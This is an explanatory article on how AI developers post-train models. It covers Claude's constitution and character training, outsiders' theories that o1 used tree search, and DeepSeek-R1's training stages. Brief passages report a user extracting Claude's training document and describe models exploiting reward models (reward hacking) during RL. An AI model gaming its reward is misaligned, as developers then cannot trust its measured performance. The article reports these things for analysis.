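| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
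| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | October and November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Haiku 5.5 | April to October 2026 | No | No | No |

The term "Constitutional AI" last appears in the summaries for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and "AI feedback" replaced it in October 2025. Up to Opus 4.5, the usual aim was a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. Since Mythos Preview, the aim has been an assistant whose behavior "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution", and the summaries no longer mention a method for achieving it.

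The summaries in the table are too short and irregular to show that Anthropic phased out human feedback, with Sonnet 4.6 as the turning point, though someone who already believed the story could read them that way. The summary for Sonnet 4.5 mentions no method, and the one for Haiku 4.5, a month later, mentions both human and AI feedback. Anthropic more likely shortened a paragraph than gave up both kinds of feedback and then resumed them. Character traits similarly disappear from the summaries after Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and return with Opus 4.6. The summary for Sonnet 4.6 still lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors".

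That phrase also disappears from Mythos Preview onward, but people were still involved. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also lists human annotation among the ways Anthropic acquires data.

For models up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's statements contradict the claim that AI feedback replaced human feedback. It is reasonable to infer from these models that the newest ones also use both kinds of feedback, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

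### From a list of principles to a long document

The word "constitution" has made the story harder to correct because its meaning has changed greatly since 2022. The paper's 16 principles were short instructions for criticizing an answer or choosing between two. Bai and colleagues said they had selected these principles ad hoc for research. They chose the word "constitution" partly to make the point that every developer trains a model on some set of principles, even if nobody writes them down.

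Anthropic published a constitution for Claude itself in May 2023. It kept the same format, with principles such as "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy", which Anthropic quotes in a document on its handling of personal data. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic wrote that most of the principles still dated from May 2023, and that it had added one on respect for people with disabilities after collecting suggestions from the public.

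In late 2025, Richard Weiss, a user of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5, got the model to reproduce a long description of Claude's values that was not in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used this "soul document" in training. The Transparency Hub's summary for Opus 4.5 doesn't mention the document. In this case an outsider's inference about the model's training was right, and Askell's confirmation means it now rests on a statement from the developer.

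In January 2026, Anthropic released the full document, more than 35,000 tokens long, as Claude's constitution. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced the older version partly because Claude had struggled to apply its instructions to new situations. Anthropic wrote the new text mainly for Claude and explains its intentions in it at length.

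Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives the document a "crucial role" in training and calls it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. The announcement that accompanied it, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), is more specific. Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data:

- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution
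- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- answers that fit its values
- rankings of possible answers

Only the rankings clearly correspond to the AI comparisons of 2022. The other three could all serve as text for a model to imitate, so "AI feedback" is too narrow a description of how the constitution is used in training. The list doesn't specify whether Claude consults the whole document or only a relevant passage when it ranks answers. It also doesn't cover whether human comparisons continue, because it lists only the uses of one document. In the month after the release, Anthropic named human feedback, AI feedback and the constitution together in its description of Opus 4.6.

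### Character training

The popular story fits one part of Claude's training well, namely character training. This training shapes a model's personality, affecting how it answers more than what it says. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (June 2024) disclosed that Claude 3 was the first model to go through it. The passage on training in the Claude 3 model card, published three months earlier, had not mentioned it.

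Anthropic's researchers began with a list of traits written in the first person. One includes the words "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then wrote messages a user might send that were relevant to the trait, such as questions about values. Shown the traits, it wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they matched. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings, "without the need for human interaction or feedback".

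People still decided what Claude should be like and whether the training had worked. They wrote the traits, and Anthropic describes researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model’s behavior". But nobody compared individual answers to create the training data.

In a podcast interview, Askell described character training as "like constitutional AI, but it's without any human data". That is accurate for character training, but a listener could easily take it as a description of all of Claude's training and conclude that AI feedback has replaced human feedback.

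Lambert quoted the interview in Interconnects' *Character training* in February 2025. He began the post by writing that post-training in industry is "very different" from what academic papers and open models show. His first reason was that a leading lab probably has, by his estimate, ten or more detailed internal tests for every public benchmark, and outsiders never see them. His main example of the difference was character. He thought labs surely cared about it because a model's style affects how intelligent it seems to users, yet there was almost no academic literature on it. Lambert wanted to study it himself but was "honestly not sure how to do so yet".

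Lambert's evidence was a recent change to ChatGPT. On February 15, OpenAI had switched it to a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more cheerful and referred more often to past conversations. OpenAI documented almost none of this. Lambert suggested that OpenAI might be unable to measure the change precisely, think documentation not worth the time, or fear that details would help competitors copy the personality. These reasons and the figure of ten internal tests are guesses, but anyone could easily check the lack of published research.

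### An open version

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025), the first open implementation, followed in November 2025. It was co-written by Lambert and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, among others, and called the subject "effectively unstudied in the academic literature". It reports training three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas, including a humorous one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one.

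For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, while the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these texts.

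To see what had changed, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had a judge model identify the choice. More than 25,000 such choices gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the models had acquired much the same preferences.

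The second stage also made the personas harder to dislodge. In one test, the original model answered a question in a neutral tone, and the trained model then continued after the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier's score for recognizing the persona in the continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained with DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models trained with both stages.

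Other results are less secure. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one, although Maiya and colleagues report no loss of general ability except in the malicious persona. Both drops are several times the margin of error. GLM 4.5 Air rated the answers as more coherent than those from simple prompting, but it had also supplied the examples for DPO, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend checks by human raters.

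The study shows that character training can work on small models, at low cost and in the open, but it does not reproduce Anthropic's procedure. In Anthropic's account, Claude ranked its own answers and the rankings went into a preference model, whereas the open version used a stronger outside teacher and DPO. An outside researcher encountered this difference in *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a forum post about training GPT-4.1 in a similar way. The researcher admits that the details of Anthropic's process are unknown "then or now" and takes one phase of the open version "as representative". That is sensible as long as readers remember the qualification.

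### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic has not published how many human and AI comparisons it uses for any commercial Claude model, or whether people still judge mainly helpfulness and AI models mainly harmlessness, as they did in 2022. It has not said whether it still trains a single preference model on both kinds of comparison, or which reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. It is also unclear whether character training remains a separate stage or has become part of training on the constitution. After the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the models' training data and methods as "undisclosed".

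## The belief that OpenAI's o1 relied on tree search and process rewards

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning but did not say what it had rewarded. Many outsiders concluded that OpenAI had used process rewards, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, and tree search, in which a program explores several possible next steps and pursues the promising ones. Both guesses were reasonable, because tree search had helped Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players and OpenAI had published research on process rewards.

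A developer can use tree search and process rewards during training or at test time, when the finished model answers a question. Popular accounts of o1 often did not distinguish between these uses, although evidence about how a model answers may reveal little about how its developer trained it.

### Both methods on one problem

A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 29. How many rolls are left? The solution takes two steps: 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 29 = 19.

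Suppose a model computes 4 × 12 correctly but then writes "48 − 29 = 21". An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the solution scores 0 despite the correct first step. A process reward model gives the first step a high score and the second a low one, which shows where the mistake is. An outcome reward would also give full reward to a model that writes "4 × 12 = 46" and then "46 − 29 = 19", because its two mistakes still lead to the correct answer.

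People can mark each step by hand, but this is expensive. A developer can instead have a model finish the solution several times from the same step. If 7 of 8 attempts that start from "4 × 12 = 48" reach 19, the step scores 0.875. If none of the attempts that start from "4 + 12 = 16" reach 19, that step scores 0. These scores depend on the model that finishes the solutions, so they can be a poor guide for training a different model.

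Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree with the problem at its root and a possible reasoning step on each branch. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a proposed roadmap for reproducing o1, divide each round of the search into four stages:

1. **Selection.** The program follows the most promising branches from the root to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a few possible next steps, written by the language model.
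3. **Evaluation.** It estimates how likely the new position is to lead to a correct answer, either by quickly finishing the solution or by consulting a value model.
4. **Backpropagation.** It uses the result to update the average for every step on the path.

In the selection stage, a common rule is to choose the step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

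Here $s$ is the reasoning so far, $Q(s,a)$ is the average result after taking step $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the language model assigns to that step. $N(s)$ is the number of steps tried from $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ there, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration.

Suppose the program has tried "4 × 12 = 48" four times, with three successes, and "4 + 12 = 16" once, without success. If the language model gave them probabilities of 60% and 40% and $c$ is 1, their values are 1.02 and 0.45, so the program tries the multiplication again. The second term shrinks as the program repeats a step and grows slowly while it tries others, so it occasionally returns to steps it has tried less. After a fixed number of rounds, the program chooses whichever first step it has tried most often.

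A process reward model can handle evaluation in the third stage, so the two methods combine well. A developer can also train the language model on the best paths, so that it learns to find them without a search. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go this way.

### From the 2023 paper to Q*

In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and other OpenAI researchers published a paper on verifying mathematical solutions step by step. As Zeng and colleagues summarize it, human annotators marked the intermediate steps of solutions written by a language model. The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of many answers. The benefit of generating more answers leveled off with outcome rewards but not with process rewards.

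"Let's Verify Step by Step" is good evidence that OpenAI had a working process reward model more than a year before o1. But the researchers used the reward model to choose among finished answers, not as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the paper is about an earlier language model.

News reports in November 2023 about an unreleased OpenAI project called Q* prompted speculation that OpenAI was using search. The name encouraged this because A* is a well-known search algorithm and Q* is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for the value of the best available action. Lambert published a hypothesis about Q* that he later used in his first account of o1. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he also recalls talk of "self-play" in Q* and of a team working on search under Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for poker programs. By the time o1 appeared,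 many people already had an explanation for it, though none of this material described how OpenAI had trained it.

### What OpenAI disclosed at the launch

In its o1 launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024), OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". In the system card published the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the o1 models were "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought". The card's training section gives more detail on data sources and filtering than on methods, and mentions neither tree search nor process rewards.

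The launch post did describe choosing among many answers, in two tests. On AIME, a competition for strong high school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer per problem. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI used a "learned scoring function" to rank 1,000 answers. For the International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training wrote many programs for each problem, and OpenAI used tests and another learned scoring function to choose 50 to submit. The chosen programs earned 213 points, compared with 156 for a random selection.

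These results show that OpenAI had trained a model to judge o1's solutions, which made process rewards more plausible, but OpenAI did not specify whether this model scored individual steps or only whole answers. OpenAI reported the results separately from its single-answer results, so they are not evidence that o1 ranked hundreds of answers for every customer question.

Outsiders' explanations soon went further. On September 17, the blog post *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024) said OpenAI had probably combined reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search and possibly self-play. The post also quotes OpenAI's description of its algorithm, which mentions neither tree search nor self-play. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) suggested that the model "might generate multiple candidate reasoning paths in parallel" and select among them. In October, *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI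 o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) gave formulas, labeled a "hypothesis", for training o1 using PPO with a reward at every step.

All three were openly speculative. The tutorial *Primers • OpenAI o1* was less careful. It suggests that o1 could improve later models by "generating search traces during inference". It presents training on these traces as a possibility, but assumes that o1 produces them.

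### Rush's four candidates

In a lecture on o1 in late 2024, the computer scientist Sasha Rush listed four possible explanations, which he called "suspects". *o1 a technical primer*, a forum post based partly on the lecture, explains each of them. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the problem about the rolls.

| Candidate | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Samples many solutions and trains the model on those that pass a check | Keeps solutions that end in 19 |
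| Process rewards | Scores partial solutions and trains the model against the scores | Rewards "4 × 12 = 48" even if the next step is wrong |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | Uses scores to guide a search and trains the model on the results | Builds a tree of steps and trains on the best path |
| Learning to correct | Joins wrong and right attempts into one chain and trains the model on it | Writes "21", then "wait, that's wrong", then 19 |

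The candidates overlap, since a process reward model could also do the checking in guess and check. According to the primer, Rush thought something involving process rewards was most likely. The primer described learning to correct as unlikely, because OpenAI's researchers had said that o1's self-correction emerged without explicit instruction. It also noted that methods like AlphaZero's were complex and expensive and had had little success in open research.

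One reader of *o1 a technical primer* warned against drawing strong conclusions from single sentences in the launch post, because the post was marketing. Another replied that the chains of thought OpenAI had published, which often used "Wait" and "Alternatively", showed that the model did reconsider its work. The warning still applies to the training method, which the published chains do not reveal. It also applies to omissions, because OpenAI could easily have left process rewards out of a marketing post even if it had used them.

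### How Lambert changed his mind

Soon after the launch, Lambert concluded that OpenAI had rewarded each reasoning step during training. He also thought that o1 used a shallow search at test time, with a verifier assessing possible next steps. In December 2024, he argued in Interconnects for a simpler explanation, that o1 writes one long chain of thought and that OpenAI trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes, as in RLVR. Of Rush's candidate explanations, that left "guess and check" and "learning to correct." Lambert answered "No" to Rush's question of whether OpenAI used Monte Carlo tree search in training.

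One practical reason he gave was that a search like AlphaZero's needs a model to write one reasoning step at a time, branch off and have each branch checked. This is straightforward in a board game, where each move is a step, but reasoning in ordinary language has no fixed steps.

His best evidence came from his own work on Tülu 3. When Ai2 continued the RLVR stage for much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. Ai2 had rewarded only outcomes, so such self-checking does not require process rewards or a search tree. Because the observation is about Ai2's model, it shows only that OpenAI could have done without either.

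Lambert also thought the simpler account fitted the "Bitter Lesson", an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. This is weak support, because Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale best. Zeng and colleagues' roadmap has search as one of its four main components, and it opens with a quotation from the same essay.

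Lambert's new account still allowed for feedback on intermediate steps. He proposed that when o1 reached a wrong answer, another model would find the mistake and write a better next step, from which o1 could continue. He admitted that this was "in spirit very close to process rewards", though it would not require checking every step. In a footnote, he added that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples. While correcting one unsupported claim, he also wrote, without a source, that OpenAI "uses extensive LLM-as-a-judge feedback" on partial chains.

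The accusation in Lambert's title, that talk of search was a "PSYOP", is not well supported. He argued that OpenAI's presentation of o1 made people think it used search, but the launch post never mentions tree search. One reader commented that they had taken OpenAI at its word and concluded that o1 did not use search, because OpenAI called it a model, not a system, and each published chain of thought was a single sequence of text. Lambert's own earlier posts then convinced this reader that hidden search was "very possible".

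### The argument from the plot

Much of the case for search at test time rested on two scatter plots in the launch post. They show o1's accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with the computing power used in training and with the computing power used to answer. OpenAI can decide how long to train, so readers assumed that it could also decide how much computing power o1 uses on an answer. Tree search would allow this, since a program can explore more or fewer branches.

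Lambert showed that OpenAI could have produced the second plot without any such control, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and calculating each group's accuracy. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 60 answers to one problem.

| Approximate length | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 | 10 | 50% |
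| 32,000 tokens | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Each group's answers are four times as long as the previous group's. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI used, the three points are evenly spaced and form a straight rising line. Nobody ran a search or told the model how long to think.

The method needs enough answers of every length for each problem, as Lambert noted. Otherwise, the problems in one group may be harder than those in another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, shows that on a set of competition problems, the model used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. If a researcher pooled all the answers, the longest would come mostly from hard problems, and accuracy could appear to fall with length.

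The argument shows that the plot isn't evidence for search, but not how OpenAI made the plot. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it tested o1 "on the maximal test-time compute setting" unless otherwise stated, which suggests it had some control over how much compute o1 used. That setting could be a limit on length or, as Lambert suggested, an instruction about how long to think, so it isn't evidence for tree search either.

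The argument also doesn't rule out tree search during training. OpenAI could have used it to produce good chains of thought, then trained o1 to write similar ones in a single pass. The reader who had taken OpenAI at its word suggested a similar method: a reward model picks the best of several answers, and the developer writes chains that move from a worse answer to the best one.

### What OpenAI's researchers added

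Three o1 researchers discussed the model in a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The host opened the subject by acknowledging that they could reveal only so much. Akkaya confirmed that OpenAI had trained the o1 models with reinforcement learning "to be able to think".

Brown said the team had discussed how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself. They then tried letting it think for longer, at first as a baseline, and these abilities developed "almost emergently". He described Monte Carlo tree search as AlphaGo's way of thinking, "a particular form of reasoning that worked well for Go", but not for poker. He liked that o1's way of thinking worked in many domains. His account makes an explicit tree at test time less likely, though he did not directly rule one out.

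Lightman, first author on the 2023 paper, recalled that OpenAI had built "various different bespoke systems" for mathematics. A model trained with the method that led to o1 then scored higher than all of them, and its chains of thought showed it noticing mistakes and starting again. If those systems included the step-by-step verifier from 2023, his remark suggests that OpenAI had moved on to a different method. But Lightman did not name the systems, and the new method could have kept parts of them.

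OpenAI itself said that it used reinforcement learning for o1 and that backtracking emerged during the work. Outsiders inferred that o1 answers in one chain without a search tree, and the published chains and Brown's remarks support this fairly well. Whether OpenAI used process rewards or tree search in training remains open, since the researchers neither confirmed nor denied it in the interview.

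Sequoia Capital's page introducing the interview describes o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". A reader who knows that AlphaGo used tree search could take this as confirmation that o1 does too, although the researchers themselves contrasted o1 with AlphaGo.

### What replicators built on the belief

Some researchers designed their own systems around this belief. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce o1's abilities that began on the day o1 was released. The researchers first studied the eight chains of thought OpenAI had published. The longest, on a mathematical problem, had 18,751 tokens and contained the word "Wait" 14 times. They thought the pattern of trying, reflecting and backtracking in these chains resembled a tree search, so they built search trees to produce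 training data.

A model with 7 billion parameters generated three possible next steps after each step, up to a depth of ten. Without pruning, the last level alone would have had 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, steps. A process reward model therefore scored the steps, and the program continued only from the best ones. The open reward model tried first was unreliable on hard problems, so OpenAI's own o1-mini replaced it.

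The researchers then turned each tree into one long text. A program followed the path to the correct answer but detoured into wrong branches, adding an explanation of each mistake. Models trained on these raw texts performed poorly, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to flow better. They called training on the result "journey learning". In terms of Rush's list, they used process rewards and search to produce data for learning to correct.

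The final dataset had 327 examples. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, one model solved 47.0% after training on the long texts, compared with 38.6% after training on direct solutions from the same trees. A second model solved 42.8%, compared with 34.8%. This is a substantial gain for so little data, although both models had already been fine-tuned on other solutions, about 120,000 for the first and 6,998 for the second. Part of the gain may also come from GPT-4o's rewriting, which the paper describes only for the long texts.

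Qin and colleagues wrote that they believed journey learning was the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had "successfully decoded". Later in the paper, they called their explanation of o1 a hypothesis and said they lacked the evidence to verify it. Their experiment showed that a small model can benefit from examples with mistakes and corrections. It could not verify their explanation of o1, because they trained the model with SFT and a little DPO, whereas OpenAI had credited o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning.

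Zeng and colleagues relied more on argument than on experiments. They assumed OpenAI probably used a process reward model for mathematics and code, because the chains of reasoning are long and a single reward at the end gives little guidance. They also thought OpenAI probably used tree search in training, since a program can generate many solutions in parallel and check them against known answers. They counted best-of-N sampling, which generates several complete answers and keeps the best, as the simplest form of tree search.

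For test time, however, they thought o1 more likely revised a single chain of thought. OpenAI's examples looked like this, and searching a tree of such long chains would take a lot of compute. A search guided by a reward model can also find answers that exploit the model's errors, so accuracy falls as the search grows. OpenAI, however, had reported that o1's accuracy kept rising. On this point, their roadmap agrees with Lambert's article from the same month.

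They nevertheless described o1's longer thinking as "a kind of search", and the trial and error of reinforcement learning as another kind. Lambert likewise wrote that reinforcement learning algorithms search for higher rewards. o1 used search in this broad sense, as would any model trained by reinforcement learning, but nobody outside OpenAI had shown that it used search in the narrow sense of a program that builds and explores a tree. As with "RLHF", a reader can accept the broad claim and end up believing the narrow one.

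The hedges are also uneven. Zeng and colleagues labeled their sections on o1's rewards and search "speculation", but they ended their abstract by saying that the components of the roadmap show "how learning and search drive o1's advancement". Someone who read only the abstract would not learn that OpenAI's use of search was an assumption.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned both methods

The strongest evidence that a developer could train a reasoning model without either method came from DeepSeek in January 2025. The company trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, with rewards for correct final answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to reconsider its own steps. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process rewards and tree search among the unsuccessful attempts that the company dropped.

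DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning process rewards. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning, which doesn't divide as neatly as the problem about the rolls. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the language model learns to exploit a process reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, the use that the 2023 paper had tested.

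When DeepSeek tried tree search, it had the model divide its answers into tagged steps and used a value model to guide the search. It then trained both models on the solutions found and repeated the process. There are far more possible continuations in text than in chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each position, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The method also needed a value model that could reliably judge unfinished reasoning, and such a model was difficult to train. AlphaGo's value model had improved steadily along with the player, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with language.

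These reasons are informative, but DeepSeek did not publish scores for the failed attempts, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were. It also cautioned that its failures did not prove the methods unworkable. *DeepSearch* (2025) later described a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning with tree search built in. It averaged 62.95 on six mathematics tests, compared with 49.46 for the small distilled version of R1 from which the training started. That difference reflects all the training in between, not just the search, and the model is tiny compared with R1. But it does combine reinforcement learning with tree search successfully, which DeepSeek had failed to do.

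DeepSeek's experience is even weaker evidence about o1. It proves that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without process rewards or tree search, so o1's abilities are no longer evidence that OpenAI used either. But OpenAI had different models and years of its own research on verifying reasoning steps, and could have made these methods work where DeepSeek failed.

### The belief in 2026

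The belief about process rewards persisted after these developments. In June 2026, Roitman wrote in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's approach "is believed to use" process reward models, while conceding that OpenAI had not disclosed the recipe. The guide bases the claim on the 2023 paper and the o1 system card. The paper shows that OpenAI had studied the method, but the card's account of training supports only the claim that OpenAI used reinforcement learning.

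Roitman's wording is accurate, since many people did believe this and OpenAI has not ruled it out. But Roitman doesn't say who believes it, or that Lambert, one of the best-known proponents, had largely changed his mind 18 months earlier.

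## What DeepSeek-R1 did and what was said of it

OpenAI never published a recipe for o1, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025 with a report that lists the training stages. A peer-reviewed version of the report appeared in Nature in September. Outsiders could look up how DeepSeek had trained R1, so this case tests whether disclosure prevents folk narratives. Disclosure did not entirely prevent them here. One claim is that DeepSeek made R1 by pure reinforcement learning, without supervised data. Another is that GRPO was the ingredient that mattered and made PPO obsolete.

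### Where the claims appear

On September 17, 2025, the day the Nature paper came out, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said DeepSeek's main innovation was to use a method "known as pure reinforcement learning to create R1". The article, reprinted from Nature's news pages, contrasted this with teaching a model to follow reasoning examples selected by people. An undated web summary with the same title as the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has a headline about "pure RL without any human labels", but a few lines down it lists four training stages, including supervised fine-tuning.

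The phrase "pure reinforcement learning" came from DeepSeek. The abstract of the January report, *DeepSeek-R1*, distinguished R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, from R1, which used "multi-stage training and cold-start data before RL". The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), names R1 in its title, but its abstract credits "pure reinforcement learning" and names neither model. A reader who stops at the abstract will naturally confuse the two models, although the body of the paper describes both recipes. A Japanese press summary from Nature Asia avoided the mistake by mentioning that R1 had an additional training stage under human supervision.

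The claim about GRPO usually takes a milder form in print. Scientific American mentions the algorithm only as a way to boost efficiency. Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025) that methods without a value network are "practically preferred" because training one is expensive. *What Broke & Why*, a guide from November 2026, treats GRPO as the starting point of the whole subject and presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as repairs that researchers made after finding flaws in its formula. That is wrong for RLOO, which Liu and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper, five years before GRPO. None of these sources calls PPO obsolete, but a reader who meets only GRPO and its variants could easily conclude that it is.

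### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero, the experimental model, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning because DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning a model could find.

At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with its reasoning and its final answer in separate tags. Programs rewarded correctness and format by comparing mathematical answers with a reference, running code against tests and checking the tags. DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage. It then updated the model with GRPO, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Nobody wrote or ranked solutions for this run, but it depended on reference answers and test cases.

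"Pure reinforcement learning" is a fair description of this run, as long as "pure" refers only to post-training.

But R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Because it had trained only on reasoning problems, it was also weak at writing and open-ended questions.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the stages in detail:

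1. **Cold-start SFT.** R1-Zero solved thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more of it by following their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this data.
2. **Reasoning RL.** DeepSeek applied GRPO with rewards for correct answers, as for R1-Zero, and added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
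3. **Second SFT.** The model from the second stage answered a large set of reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers, a form of rejection sampling. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, partly from the training data of its chat model DeepSeek-V3.
4. **Final RL.** For another 1,700 steps, GRPO used programs to score reasoning problems. In the last 400 steps, it also used reward models to score helpfulness and safety on other prompts.

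The third stage started again from the base model, according to the training settings in the appendix. R1 therefore inherited the results of the earlier reinforcement learning only by imitating answers that the second-stage model had written. This makes "without supervised data" even less accurate than the list of stages suggests.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, so the final stage included AI feedback. DeepSeek kept this part short because R1 began to exploit the reward model. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

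DeepSeek published scores for every stage, which show what the extra training achieved.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics competition (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
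| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did better than R1 on two of the three reasoning tests. The cold start lowered reasoning scores, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. The extra stages mainly made the model more useful to people. R1-Zero followed precise instructions less well than its base model, which scored 58.6, and R1 did much better than both. The largest gain on open-ended answers came in the final stage, when DeepSeek used the reward models.

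DeepSeek's stated reasons match these results. It calls the motivation for the cold start "primarily product-driven". It accepted slightly worse coding performance from the language reward because people found the output easier to read. In its list of findings, it calls both reinforcement learning and SFT "indispensable". Reinforcement learning let the model find ways of reasoning that people had not written down, while SFT covered tasks such as creative writing, for which DeepSeek had no reliable reward.

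People who say R1 was trained with pure reinforcement learning are thus describing R1-Zero. Their claim still contains an important truth, because most of R1's supervised reasoning data came from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that "just using pure reinforcement learning" can give very high performance, and R1-Zero supports that statement.

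Most of the project's GPU time went to R1-Zero, which took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek counted for the two models and their data. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000. The subtitle of Scientific American's article gives the cost of making the model as about this much, but the article adds that the base model had cost roughly $6 million.

### The distilled models

DeepSeek also released six smaller models with "R1" in their names, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. If someone runs one of these on a laptop and calls it R1, the popular claim is almost the reverse of how DeepSeek trained that model.

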